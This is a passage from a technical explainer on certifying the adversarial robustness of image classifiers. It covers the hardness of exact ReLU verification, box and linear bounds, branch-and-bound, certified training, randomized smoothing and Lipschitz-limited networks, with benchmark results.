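| 100 or more | 2^100, or about 10^30 |

According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), the number of regions for m units and d inputs grows no faster than m^d and never exceeds 2^m. Adding pixels beyond 100 inputs therefore cannot raise the maximum for this layer, but adding units can.

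A small perturbation reaches only some of the regions, because many units stay on or stay off throughout. If only 20 of the 100 units can switch, at most 2^20 combinations remain, about a million. Input dimension affects how many units can switch. If an image's root-mean-square brightness is 0.5, a unit's signal in a fully connected first layer with standard random weights is typically about 0.5, whatever the input dimension d. Changing every input number by up to 2/255 can shift that signal by about 0.0063√d. That can switch about 27% of the units for an MNIST digit, 51% for a CIFAR-10 photograph and practically all of them for a 224-by-224 colour image. In a convolutional first layer where each unit reads 27 numbers, the share is about 5% at any image size, but the number of units that can switch grows in proportion to the image size.

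### Hard in theory, even with few inputs

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether any input violates the property being verified. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that could always find one quickly, or rule one out, would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

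The proof works because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Let each input stand for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The ReLU max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. More units can exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Proving that no input meets all the conditions is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

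An annual competition for neural network verifiers includes 100 networks of this kind, with 2 to 100 inputs. In the 2026 edition, four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many puzzles are much easier.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers but only five inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions about 45 such networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The small number of inputs helps because a verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes and check each one separately. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes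 for five inputs, but 2^3072 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

One might hope that the exponential cost depends on the input dimension alone, so that for a few inputs the time would grow only modestly with the network's width n. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that this is not so, under standard assumptions. Going through all the regions of a network with ℓ layers takes roughly

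n^((ℓ − 1)d)

steps. For a fixed number of layers, they show that every method needs a power of n that grows in proportion to d in the worst case. This assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about logic puzzles like the one above. With one hidden layer and five inputs, doubling the width multiplies the estimate by 32.

Depth alone is also enough to make the problem hard. Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. The networks in these proofs encode puzzles, so trained image classifiers may be easier to verify. However, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), random noise in the weights does not make exact verification easy.

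### Pushing a box through the layers

Since exact methods can take so long, verifiers first try to bound the scores. The cheapest way is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input number and computes a range for each unit in the next layer, treating every input separately. If input j can vary by up to r_j, a unit with weights w_j can vary by up to

|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |w_d|r_d.

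A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero, and the calculation moves on to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label is certified. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The resulting box contains every output that the network can produce, but it usually contains many impossible ones too, because separate ranges ignore how the units' values depend on one another. This error can grow with the input dimension. Take a d-by-d matrix with perpendicular rows whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. (Such a matrix exists whenever d is a power of two.) Suppose a network multiplies its input by this matrix and then by the transpose, which undoes the first multiplication. The output equals the input, so changing each input by at most e changes each output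 by at most e. The box calculation gives a different answer:

1. Each value after the first multiplication is a sum of d inputs with weights of size 1/√d, so it can vary by up to √d · e.
2. Each output is a sum of d such values, again with weights of size 1/√d, so its computed range is √d · √d · e = d · e in either direction.

At d = 1,024, changing each input by one grey level produces a computed range of 1,024 grey levels in either direction, about four times the full brightness range.

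After the first multiplication, each value's range is correct on its own, but it is a mistake to let all d values reach their extremes together. The matrix preserves l2 length, and the perturbation's length is at most √d · e. If every value changed by √d · e, the length of the change would be d · e.

Widening the middle layer does not change the result. With m > d middle values and weights of size 1/√m, the first range is d · e/√m and the final range is still d · e. Depth has a much stronger effect. Repeating the pair of multiplications k times leaves the function unchanged, but the computed range becomes d^k · e.

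If the network used the identity matrix both times, it would compute the same function and the box bound would be exact. So whether this method can prove a property depends on the network's weights, not just on the function they compute. Similarly, the designers of one set of problems in the 2026 competition rewrote existing networks into equivalent ones in which more ReLUs can switch, which made the same properties harder for other verifiers to prove.

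### Lines and splits

Linear relaxation tracks how each value depends on the input. It bounds each ReLU above and below by linear functions. Substituting these functions backwards through the layers gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input, so minimizing it is as easy as certifying a linear classifier. The matrix example needs no approximation, so the two matrices cancel and the bound is exactly e.

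Error enters only at ReLUs whose input can be either negative or positive. If the input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU's output is never above the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u.

The two-input network used earlier to illustrate PGD shows the benefit. Its margin is

25 − a + b − 2 · max(0, 3a + b − 1),

where a and b are the changes in grey levels. Suppose each change is limited to 3. The signal entering the ReLU then lies between −13 and 11. The box method assumes the worst for each term separately and gets 25 − 3 − 3 − 22 = −3, which proves nothing. But the ReLU outputs 11 only when b is 3, while the box method also assumes that b is −3. Replacing the ReLU with its upper line, 11(z + 13)/24, gives a margin of at least 14 − 3.75a + 0.083b. This is never below 2.5, so the label is safe.

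At a limit of 3.35, the linear bound fails too. A verifier can then use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. With the ReLU on, the margin is exactly 27 − 7a − b, which is at least 0.2. With it off, the margin is 25 − a + b, which is at least 18.3. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

| Limit on each change | Box bound | Linear bound | Bound after splitting | True smallest margin |
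|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.35 | −6.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In a real network many ReLUs can switch, and k of them can produce 2^k cases. Branch-and-bound saves work when the bounds settle a case before the verifier has fixed every ReLU. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses this method. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes them by gradient ascent, and includes the on-or-off constraints from each split in the next calculation. It also tightens the bounds with additional constraints called cutting planes.

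Choosing better lines alone is not enough. Suppose a network subtracts one ReLU from an identical copy, so the result is always 0. If z ranges from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows each copy to take any value between 0 and 0.5 at z = 0, so their difference can be as large as 0.5 in either direction. Any method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time has this weakness. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Hadi Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds such methods can achieve, and even these left the wide gap to attacks described at the start. Splitting the ReLUs, or adding constraints that link several of them, can overcome this limit but requires more computation.

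### Training networks to be provable

Even with branch-and-bound, verifiers can prove very little about most adversarially trained networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, Alessandro De Palma (2026) tested such networks on the first 500 test images of each dataset, with up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 1.2% of the images at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 and none at 8/255. This is firmer evidence than the "about 0%" that Melis and colleagues reported from ten images. Networks of the same design that De Palma trained for certification reached 64.4% and 35.8% on the same images at those radii, so the difference again came from training. One adversarially trained network did better on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, where the verifier certified 17.4% of the images at 1/255.

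Certified training computes the loss from the lowest score the bound allows for the correct class and the highest scores it allows for the others, which gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Reducing this limit trains the network to have both large margins and tight bounds.

Surprisingly, the loose box bounds work better for training than the tighter linear ones. Melis and colleagues cite two findings that may explain this: tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and so harder to minimise, and box training, unlike other methods, makes the network's own boxes tighter. Box training is delicate, though, and its first version had to increase the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the data.

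Using the box loss alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine it with an attack. A method called MTL-IBP minimises

α · (box loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on an attacked image),

and another, SABR, computes boxes for only a small part of the allowed region, around a point that an attack has found. Neither of these losses is a guaranteed upper limit any longer, so the proof has to come from branch-and-bound after training. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.05 and 0.0005 for their own combined loss on TinyImageNet. Lowering it raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

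Published improvements in certified training may partly come from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the main methods across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. They often found better settings than the published ones and concluded that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger perturbation radii.

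### How much can these methods certify?

The table gives the highest results on full test sets for ReLU networks in the comparisons by Melis and colleagues, De Palma, and Ladner and colleagues. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images shrunk to 64 pixels a side. The last column is the certified accuracy divided by the accuracy without perturbation.

| Images | Pixels a side | l-infinity radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Share of correct images certified |
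|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 67% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 68% |
| ImageNet64 | 64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | 49% |

A different approach to certification, which builds a limit on sensitivity into the network, achieved the overall record of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

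Certified accuracy is lower for the larger images even though their radius is smaller, but the number of classes also rises, from ten to 200 to 1,000, so input dimension is not the only reason. TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, and ImageNet64, with 1,000, have the same image size and radius, yet the share of correctly classified images that are certified falls from 68% to 49%. None of these networks takes 224-by-224 images, for which the best adversarially trained network keeps an empirical accuracy of 71% at a radius of 4/255.

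### Separating input dimension, width and depth

The verification competition covers a much wider range of networks, and it has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months by having Anthropic's Claude models write the code. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN settled in 2026, by proof or counterexample.

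| Problems | Inputs | Parameters | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator joined to a network that checks its images | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers, radius 1/255 | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
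| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Neither the number of inputs nor the number of parameters predicts how many problems the tool settled. The results for the image generators suggest that a large network can be manageable if only a few inputs vary. The small vision transformers were the hardest group in the table, perhaps because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

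The results also depend on which problems were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team itself supplied the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, and it left out images that a quick linear bound could already certify. The 18 VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input numbers, and results on so few selected problems are weak evidence of accuracy on a whole test set.

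These counts also depend on the tools being correct. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all images with adversarial examples from this set, so false proofs could go unnoticed. Across the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

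The clearest evidence about width comes from six networks that one of the organisers trained with MTL-IBP. They form three pairs, each with a standard and a wider version of the same seven-layer design. Both networks in a pair have the same input dimension, though their training settings may differ. For each network, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

| Images, radius | Certified, standard width | Unsettled, standard width | Certified, wider | Unsettled, wider |
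|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier left more than twice as many images unsettled for the wider network as for the standard one. The wider network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, width made almost no difference to the number of unsettled images. The competition has no similar pairs of image classifiers that differ only in depth or only in input dimension. Across all six networks, 2,994 images remained unsettled, and the verifier used about 35 days of computing time on them.

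## Why do certificates based on random noise shrink as inputs grow?

Randomized smoothing can certify networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. The share of copies given that label determines an l2 distance within which no perturbation can change the result. The formula for this distance does not contain the input dimension d, but the same distance spread over more pixels allows a smaller change to each one. Guarantees against small changes to every pixel therefore shrink as images grow.

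### A vote over noisy copies

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The noise is Gaussian: each input number gets its own independent, normally distributed change with a standard deviation of σ. The network under the noise is the base classifier, and the vote defines a new, smoothed classifier. To certify an image:

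1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute from this count a lower limit p on the candidate's true probability, using a method that overstates it at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If p is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise certify the l2 radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. (The general formula is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. The procedure assumes the worst, that the runner-up gets all the other votes.)

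With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Establishing p = 0.99 with 100,000 copies requires about 99.1% of the votes.

Noise at this level typically changes each number in an image by half the brightness range, and a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy images poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images.

### Why sampling can cover every direction here

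Random tests of an ordinary network reveal almost nothing about its worst direction, but smoothing certifies the vote over noisy copies of the image rather than the network's answer at a single point. Perturbing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base classifier still gives each point the same label, so the vote can change only because the new cloud covers some points more heavily and others less. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap, whatever the direction of δ.

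Cohen and colleagues turn this into a proof by considering every base classifier that gives the label "cat" to at least a share p of the original cloud. They ask which of these would lose the most "cat" votes after the move. It is the one that puts all its other labels on the side the cloud is moving towards, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even then, the share of "cat" votes after the move is

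Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z. In the example, "cat" keeps at least 91% of the votes after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1, and half at 1.16.

In this worst case, only the noise along δ matters, and its standard deviation is σ whichever way δ points and however many dimensions the input has. One estimated probability therefore covers all directions. The base classifier may still have adversarial examples very close to the image, but a thin region of wrong labels contains few of the noisy samples and so has little effect on the vote. Because those examples could still fool the base classifier on its own, the certificate applies only to a system that takes the vote.

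Cohen and colleagues show that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for every longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same probabilities for which the top class would lose the vote. The certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier with two classes, but it can be far too small for other classifiers. The paper constructs one whose vote is the same everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

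### What the samples cost

The number of noisy copies does not have to rise with the input dimension, but it limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 0.001^(1/n). The largest certifiable radius is therefore 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000, 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.3σ with a million. Certifying a much larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

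In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still describe smoothing as too slow for real-time use because each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of network runs. They propose a detector that refuses suspicious images, and report that it runs 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet. Its guarantee is weaker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector refused every successful attack they tried, but the proof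 covered only 62% to 82% of them. At an l2 radius of 0.5, one version also refused 94% of clean images for an ordinary network and 32% for an adversarially trained one.

### The guarantee per pixel falls with dimension

Because an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can have an l2 size of ε√d, an l2 certificate of radius R covers l-infinity perturbations only up to R/√d. For the example radius of 1.16:

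| Image | d | Guaranteed change to every number |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 10.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 5.35/255 |
| 224-by-224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.76/255 |

On the largest image, the guarantee covers less than one grey level.

Gaussian noise might simply be the wrong choice for l-infinity perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise would suit other norms. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that a large class of alternatives cannot avoid the decline. For p above 2, the largest lp radius they can certify falls at least as fast as

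d^(1/p − 1/2).

For l-infinity, the limit on the certified radius shrinks as 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. It falls sevenfold from CIFAR-10's dimension to that of a 224-by-224 colour image. The proof assumes that each number in the input gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, and that the certifier uses only the base classifier's class probabilities. At p = 2 the exponent of d is zero, so this result implies no decline for l2 radii.

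Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including noise that varies from pixel to pixel or links one pixel to another. Their main assumption is that the noise must work for every possible base classifier. Whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a share g of the votes, no lp perturbation up to size ε may change the result. For p of at least 2, the squared noise, averaged over the input numbers, must then be at least

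ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − g) / (800g²).

The proof starts by requiring the noise distribution to stay nearly the same when any allowed perturbation shifts it. Otherwise, some base classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original and change its votes. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, perturbations can be about ε√d long in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. The noise must be wide in all of these directions, and the squares of its widths add up.

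On a scale where 1 is the full brightness range, with ε = 8/255 and a lead of half the votes, the formula requires noise of at least 0.09 per number on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.61 on a 224-by-224 colour image. Gaussian noise needs about 2.6 and 18. The theorem does not rule out noise up to 30 times smaller than that, but the sevenfold growth between the two image sizes is unavoidable. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost the best smoothing can do for l-infinity perturbations.

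The conversion is less damaging on small images. On CIFAR-10, a 2022 smoothing method, described below, certified 65.5% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, which covers l-infinity changes of 2.3/255. The best ReLU verification result at 2/255 was similar, at 66.04%, but that network's ordinary accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothing method. The smoothing method had the advantage of extra training images, and its guarantees are statistical. Covering 8/255 takes an l2 radius of 1.74, and the smoothing method certified only 35.5% of images at a radius of 1.0, while verification certified 35.84% at the full 8/255.

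### Does the l2 radius shrink too?

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that even the l2 radius falls like 1/√d. They rely on a limit from Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, for noise distributions that are symmetric about zero. According to this limit, the radius is less than

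(5/√d) · ρ,

where ρ is the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise about equal to the winner's probability.

The factor 5/√d falls as the dimension d grows, but ρ may rise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a total length of about σ√d, so ρ is about σ√d and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. With σ = 0.5 and a winning probability of 0.999, the limit is 2.60 for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.51 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Xia and colleagues plot the limit with σ = 1/√d, which keeps the noise's total length at about 1. The limit then drops from 0.094 for the CIFAR-10 image to 0.013 for the larger image.

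Cohen and colleagues argue instead that the noise can grow with the image. Suppose a classifier works on small images with noise σ. It can also classify an image with twice as many pixels per side if each two-by-two block is first averaged into one pixel. Averaging four independent values halves their noise, so the larger image can carry noise of 2σ and produce the same votes, which doubles the certified radius.

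The disagreement comes down to how σ changes with the size of the image. If the winner's probability stays the same, the three possibilities are:

| What stays fixed as d grows | σ | l2 radius | l-infinity guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the noise (Xia and colleagues) | falls like 1/√d | falls like 1/√d | falls like 1/d |
| Noise per number | constant | constant | falls like 1/√d |
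| Noise left after averaging blocks (Cohen and colleagues) | grows like √d | grows like √d | constant |

The last row is compatible with Blum and colleagues' theorem, because the squared noise grows in proportion to d, as the theorem requires. They expect such noise to obscure the image eventually. Averaging prevents this if neighbouring pixels contain the same information, but it also discards the fine detail that a large image adds. At best, it preserves the accuracy and per-pixel guarantee of the small image.

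Fixing the total length of the noise seems hard to justify, since the method doesn't require the noise per pixel to fall as images grow. The question is how much more noise per pixel a classifier can tolerate on larger images. If averaging neighboring pixels lost nothing useful, it could tolerate seven times as much at 224 pixels a side as at 32.

Published results fall well short of a sevenfold gain. With noise of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 66% of images. A sevenfold gain would let an ImageNet classifier do about as well with noise of 3.5. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* by Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), a much stronger ImageNet classifier, 88.6% accurate on clean images, was right on only about 47% of images with noise of 2.0. The two tasks are not equivalent, because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of which differ in fine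 detail. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also reports that certified l2 radii had not increased on datasets with larger images.

### Smoothing smaller pieces of the image

Xia and colleagues try to reduce the dimension by splitting the image in two. From every two-by-two block, one half-image takes the pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the rest. Each half gets its own noise and its own base classifier, and the smoothed classifier adds the two sets of votes. With lower limits p₁ and p₂ on the winner's probability in the two halves, the certified radius is

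(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both probabilities equal 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.64 instead of 1.16. The radius grows by a factor of √2 because an attacker has to divide the perturbation between the two halves. If the attacker divides it equally, each half moves by only 1/√2 of the total length. However, each classifier sees only half the pixels, so its probability may be lower at the same noise level. The factor of √2 is also constant, so it doesn't change how the radius depends on d.

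Xia and colleagues report that certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose when each image was split in two, from 48.4% to 52.0% with ordinary noise training and from 54.0% to 58.4% with a training method that rewards consistent answers under noise. They tested every hundredth image and used lower noise for the split images than for the whole images. With a denoiser added, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.4%, but the proof does not fully cover that result. It treats the halves separately, whereas they rejoined the noisy halves before denoising, so each classifier's input depends on both. They justify this by assuming that a perturbation aimed at the classifier hardly affects the denoiser.

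*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* instead gathers extra information about the base classifier by measuring the winning class's probability under a second, truncated noise distribution as well as the first. According to the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), this can certify an l2 radius that grows like √d, which would keep the per-pixel guarantee constant. This is consistent with the earlier limits on Gaussian noise, which assume that the class probabilities are known under only one distribution.

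### Removing the noise first

The largest gains on ImageNet have come from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. They matched the smoothing noise to a noise level the model had trained on, ran the model once, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The certificate needs no new proof because its formula assumes nothing about the base classifier, here the denoiser and classifier combined.

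A single denoising step gave better accuracy than the many small steps diffusion models use to generate pictures. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step has all the available information about the image, and that later steps can only destroy some of it.

At larger noise levels, the denoiser often produces an image that differs noticeably from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to cope with such errors. They used the gradient to adjust the noise so that the denoised image was harder to classify, then trained on that image with its correct label.

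The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second row combines several methods, taking the best earlier smoothing result at each radius from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues. The last row shows how much the numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image can all change at once while staying within each radius.

| | l2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
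| Best before diffusion denoising | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Grey levels per number | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their figures have a standard error of four to five percentage points. Their 74% at a radius of 0.5 is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images, but the improvement at 1.5 is too large to be due to chance alone. The sample is small because certification is slow. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying one ImageNet image takes 1.5 seconds, so the 10,000 noisy copies they used per image would take about four hours on one processor.

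Shpilevskiy and colleagues return to using many denoising steps, but guide them with the original image. Their method starts from pure noise and mixes in a little of the image at each step. It tracks the image's total influence on the result and stops mixing it in when that influence reaches a fixed limit. Tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a random output can reveal about its input, give the same radius formula as ordinary smoothing. The table shows the share of 250 ImageNet images for which the procedure certified the correct label with a radius above zero.

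| Noise level σ | One denoising step | Guided steps, five votes per noisy run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.0% | 60.4% |
| 1.5 | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| 2.0 | 26.8% | 32.0% |

By these figures, smoothing falls far short of the usual l-infinity test on ImageNet, in which every number in the image may change by up to 4/255. Covering all those changes on a 224-by-224 colour image takes an l2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying that radius would require a noise level of at least 1.6, even if every copy got the same label. But at a noise level of 1.5, both methods in the table certified the correct label for fewer than half the images at every radius.

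## Can a network be built with limited sensitivity in every direction?

Randomized smoothing limits a classifier's sensitivity by averaging over noise, which takes thousands of network runs per image. The third main way of certifying a network is to build the limit into its weights, so that a single run gives both the label and the proof. Such networks exist, and adding inputs does not loosen the proof for perturbations measured by the l2 norm, but they are much less accurate than ordinary networks. The best one for ImageNet labels 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2%, at a radius that allows each input number to change by only about a tenth of a grey level if all of them change equally.

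### One limit covers every direction

The proof rests on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If L is 1 in the l2 norm, a perturbation of length 0.3, in any direction, moves the list of scores by a length of at most 0.3. The margin suffers most when half of the squared movement lowers the top score and the other half raises the runner-up. Each score then changes by 0.3/√2, and the margin shrinks by 0.3 × √2. The label is therefore safe against every perturbation shorter than

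margin / (√2 · L).

With two classes and a single score f(x), the radius is |f(x)|/L, which is the formula for a linear classifier with L in place of the weight norm. L is the same for every image, so it needs to be computed only once, and each certificate then takes one forward pass. In the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, the limited network's certified radius of 0.24 implies a margin of about 0.34, compared with 10.2 for the fragile ResNet-56.

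Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the margin and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Training therefore has to widen the margins while L stays fixed. One method, GloRo, adds an extra class to the network. This class's score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the top score, within the target radius. The network certifies an image if the top score is higher than the extra class's score.

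### Multiplying the layers' limits

A network is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. In the l2 norm, a weight layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1.

The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is over a million.

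In a random network, the product of the layers' spectral norms can far exceed the network's Lipschitz constant. By Dirksen and colleagues' estimate, a wide ReLU network with 100 hidden layers and standard random weights has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.4, up to a fixed factor. A square layer of such weights has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product over 100 layers is about 10^45.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A chain of them therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which is also the value the product rule gives. The two matrices that inflated the box bound by a factor of d in the earlier example are orthogonal, so the product rule is exact for them at any dimension.

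A ReLU network can still be less sensitive than the limit allows. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by applying a ReLU to x and to −x and adding the results. Both weight layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant at 2, although the true constant is 1. If each layer must have a norm of 1, this network can produce only half the absolute value, which halves the margin. Designers therefore prefer units that don't shrink the gradient, such as those that sort their inputs in pairs or take absolute values directly.

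Residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x), loosen the bound in a different way. The standard bound for the sum is 1 plus the constant of g. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) points out that this bound is tight only if x and g(x) point the same way, which is unlikely in a high-dimensional space. If g has a constant of 1 and its output is perpendicular to x, the sum is √2 times as long as x, but the bound allows for twice as long. Over 20 blocks, a factor of √2 compounds to about a thousand and a factor of 2 to about a million. The paper's LiResNet design makes g a single convolution, so x + g(x) is also a single convolution and its constant can be estimated directly.

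### Why attention has no finite limit

Attention, the main operation in transformers, replaces each token (one element of the input sequence) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so the input affects the output through both the weights and the values being averaged.

Two tokens, each a single number, are enough to show the effect. Let the first token be x and the second t, and let the attention weights be proportional to exp(x · x) and exp(x · t). At x = 0, the first token's output changes at a rate of

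1/2 + t²/4

per unit change in x. The rate is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, so no single constant covers all inputs. On a bounded set of inputs a finite constant does exist, but it grows with the square of the permitted size.

Researchers have designed replacements with a finite constant, for example by basing the weights on the distance between tokens. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried several and found none competitive with LiResNet. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

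### Keeping the weights orthogonal

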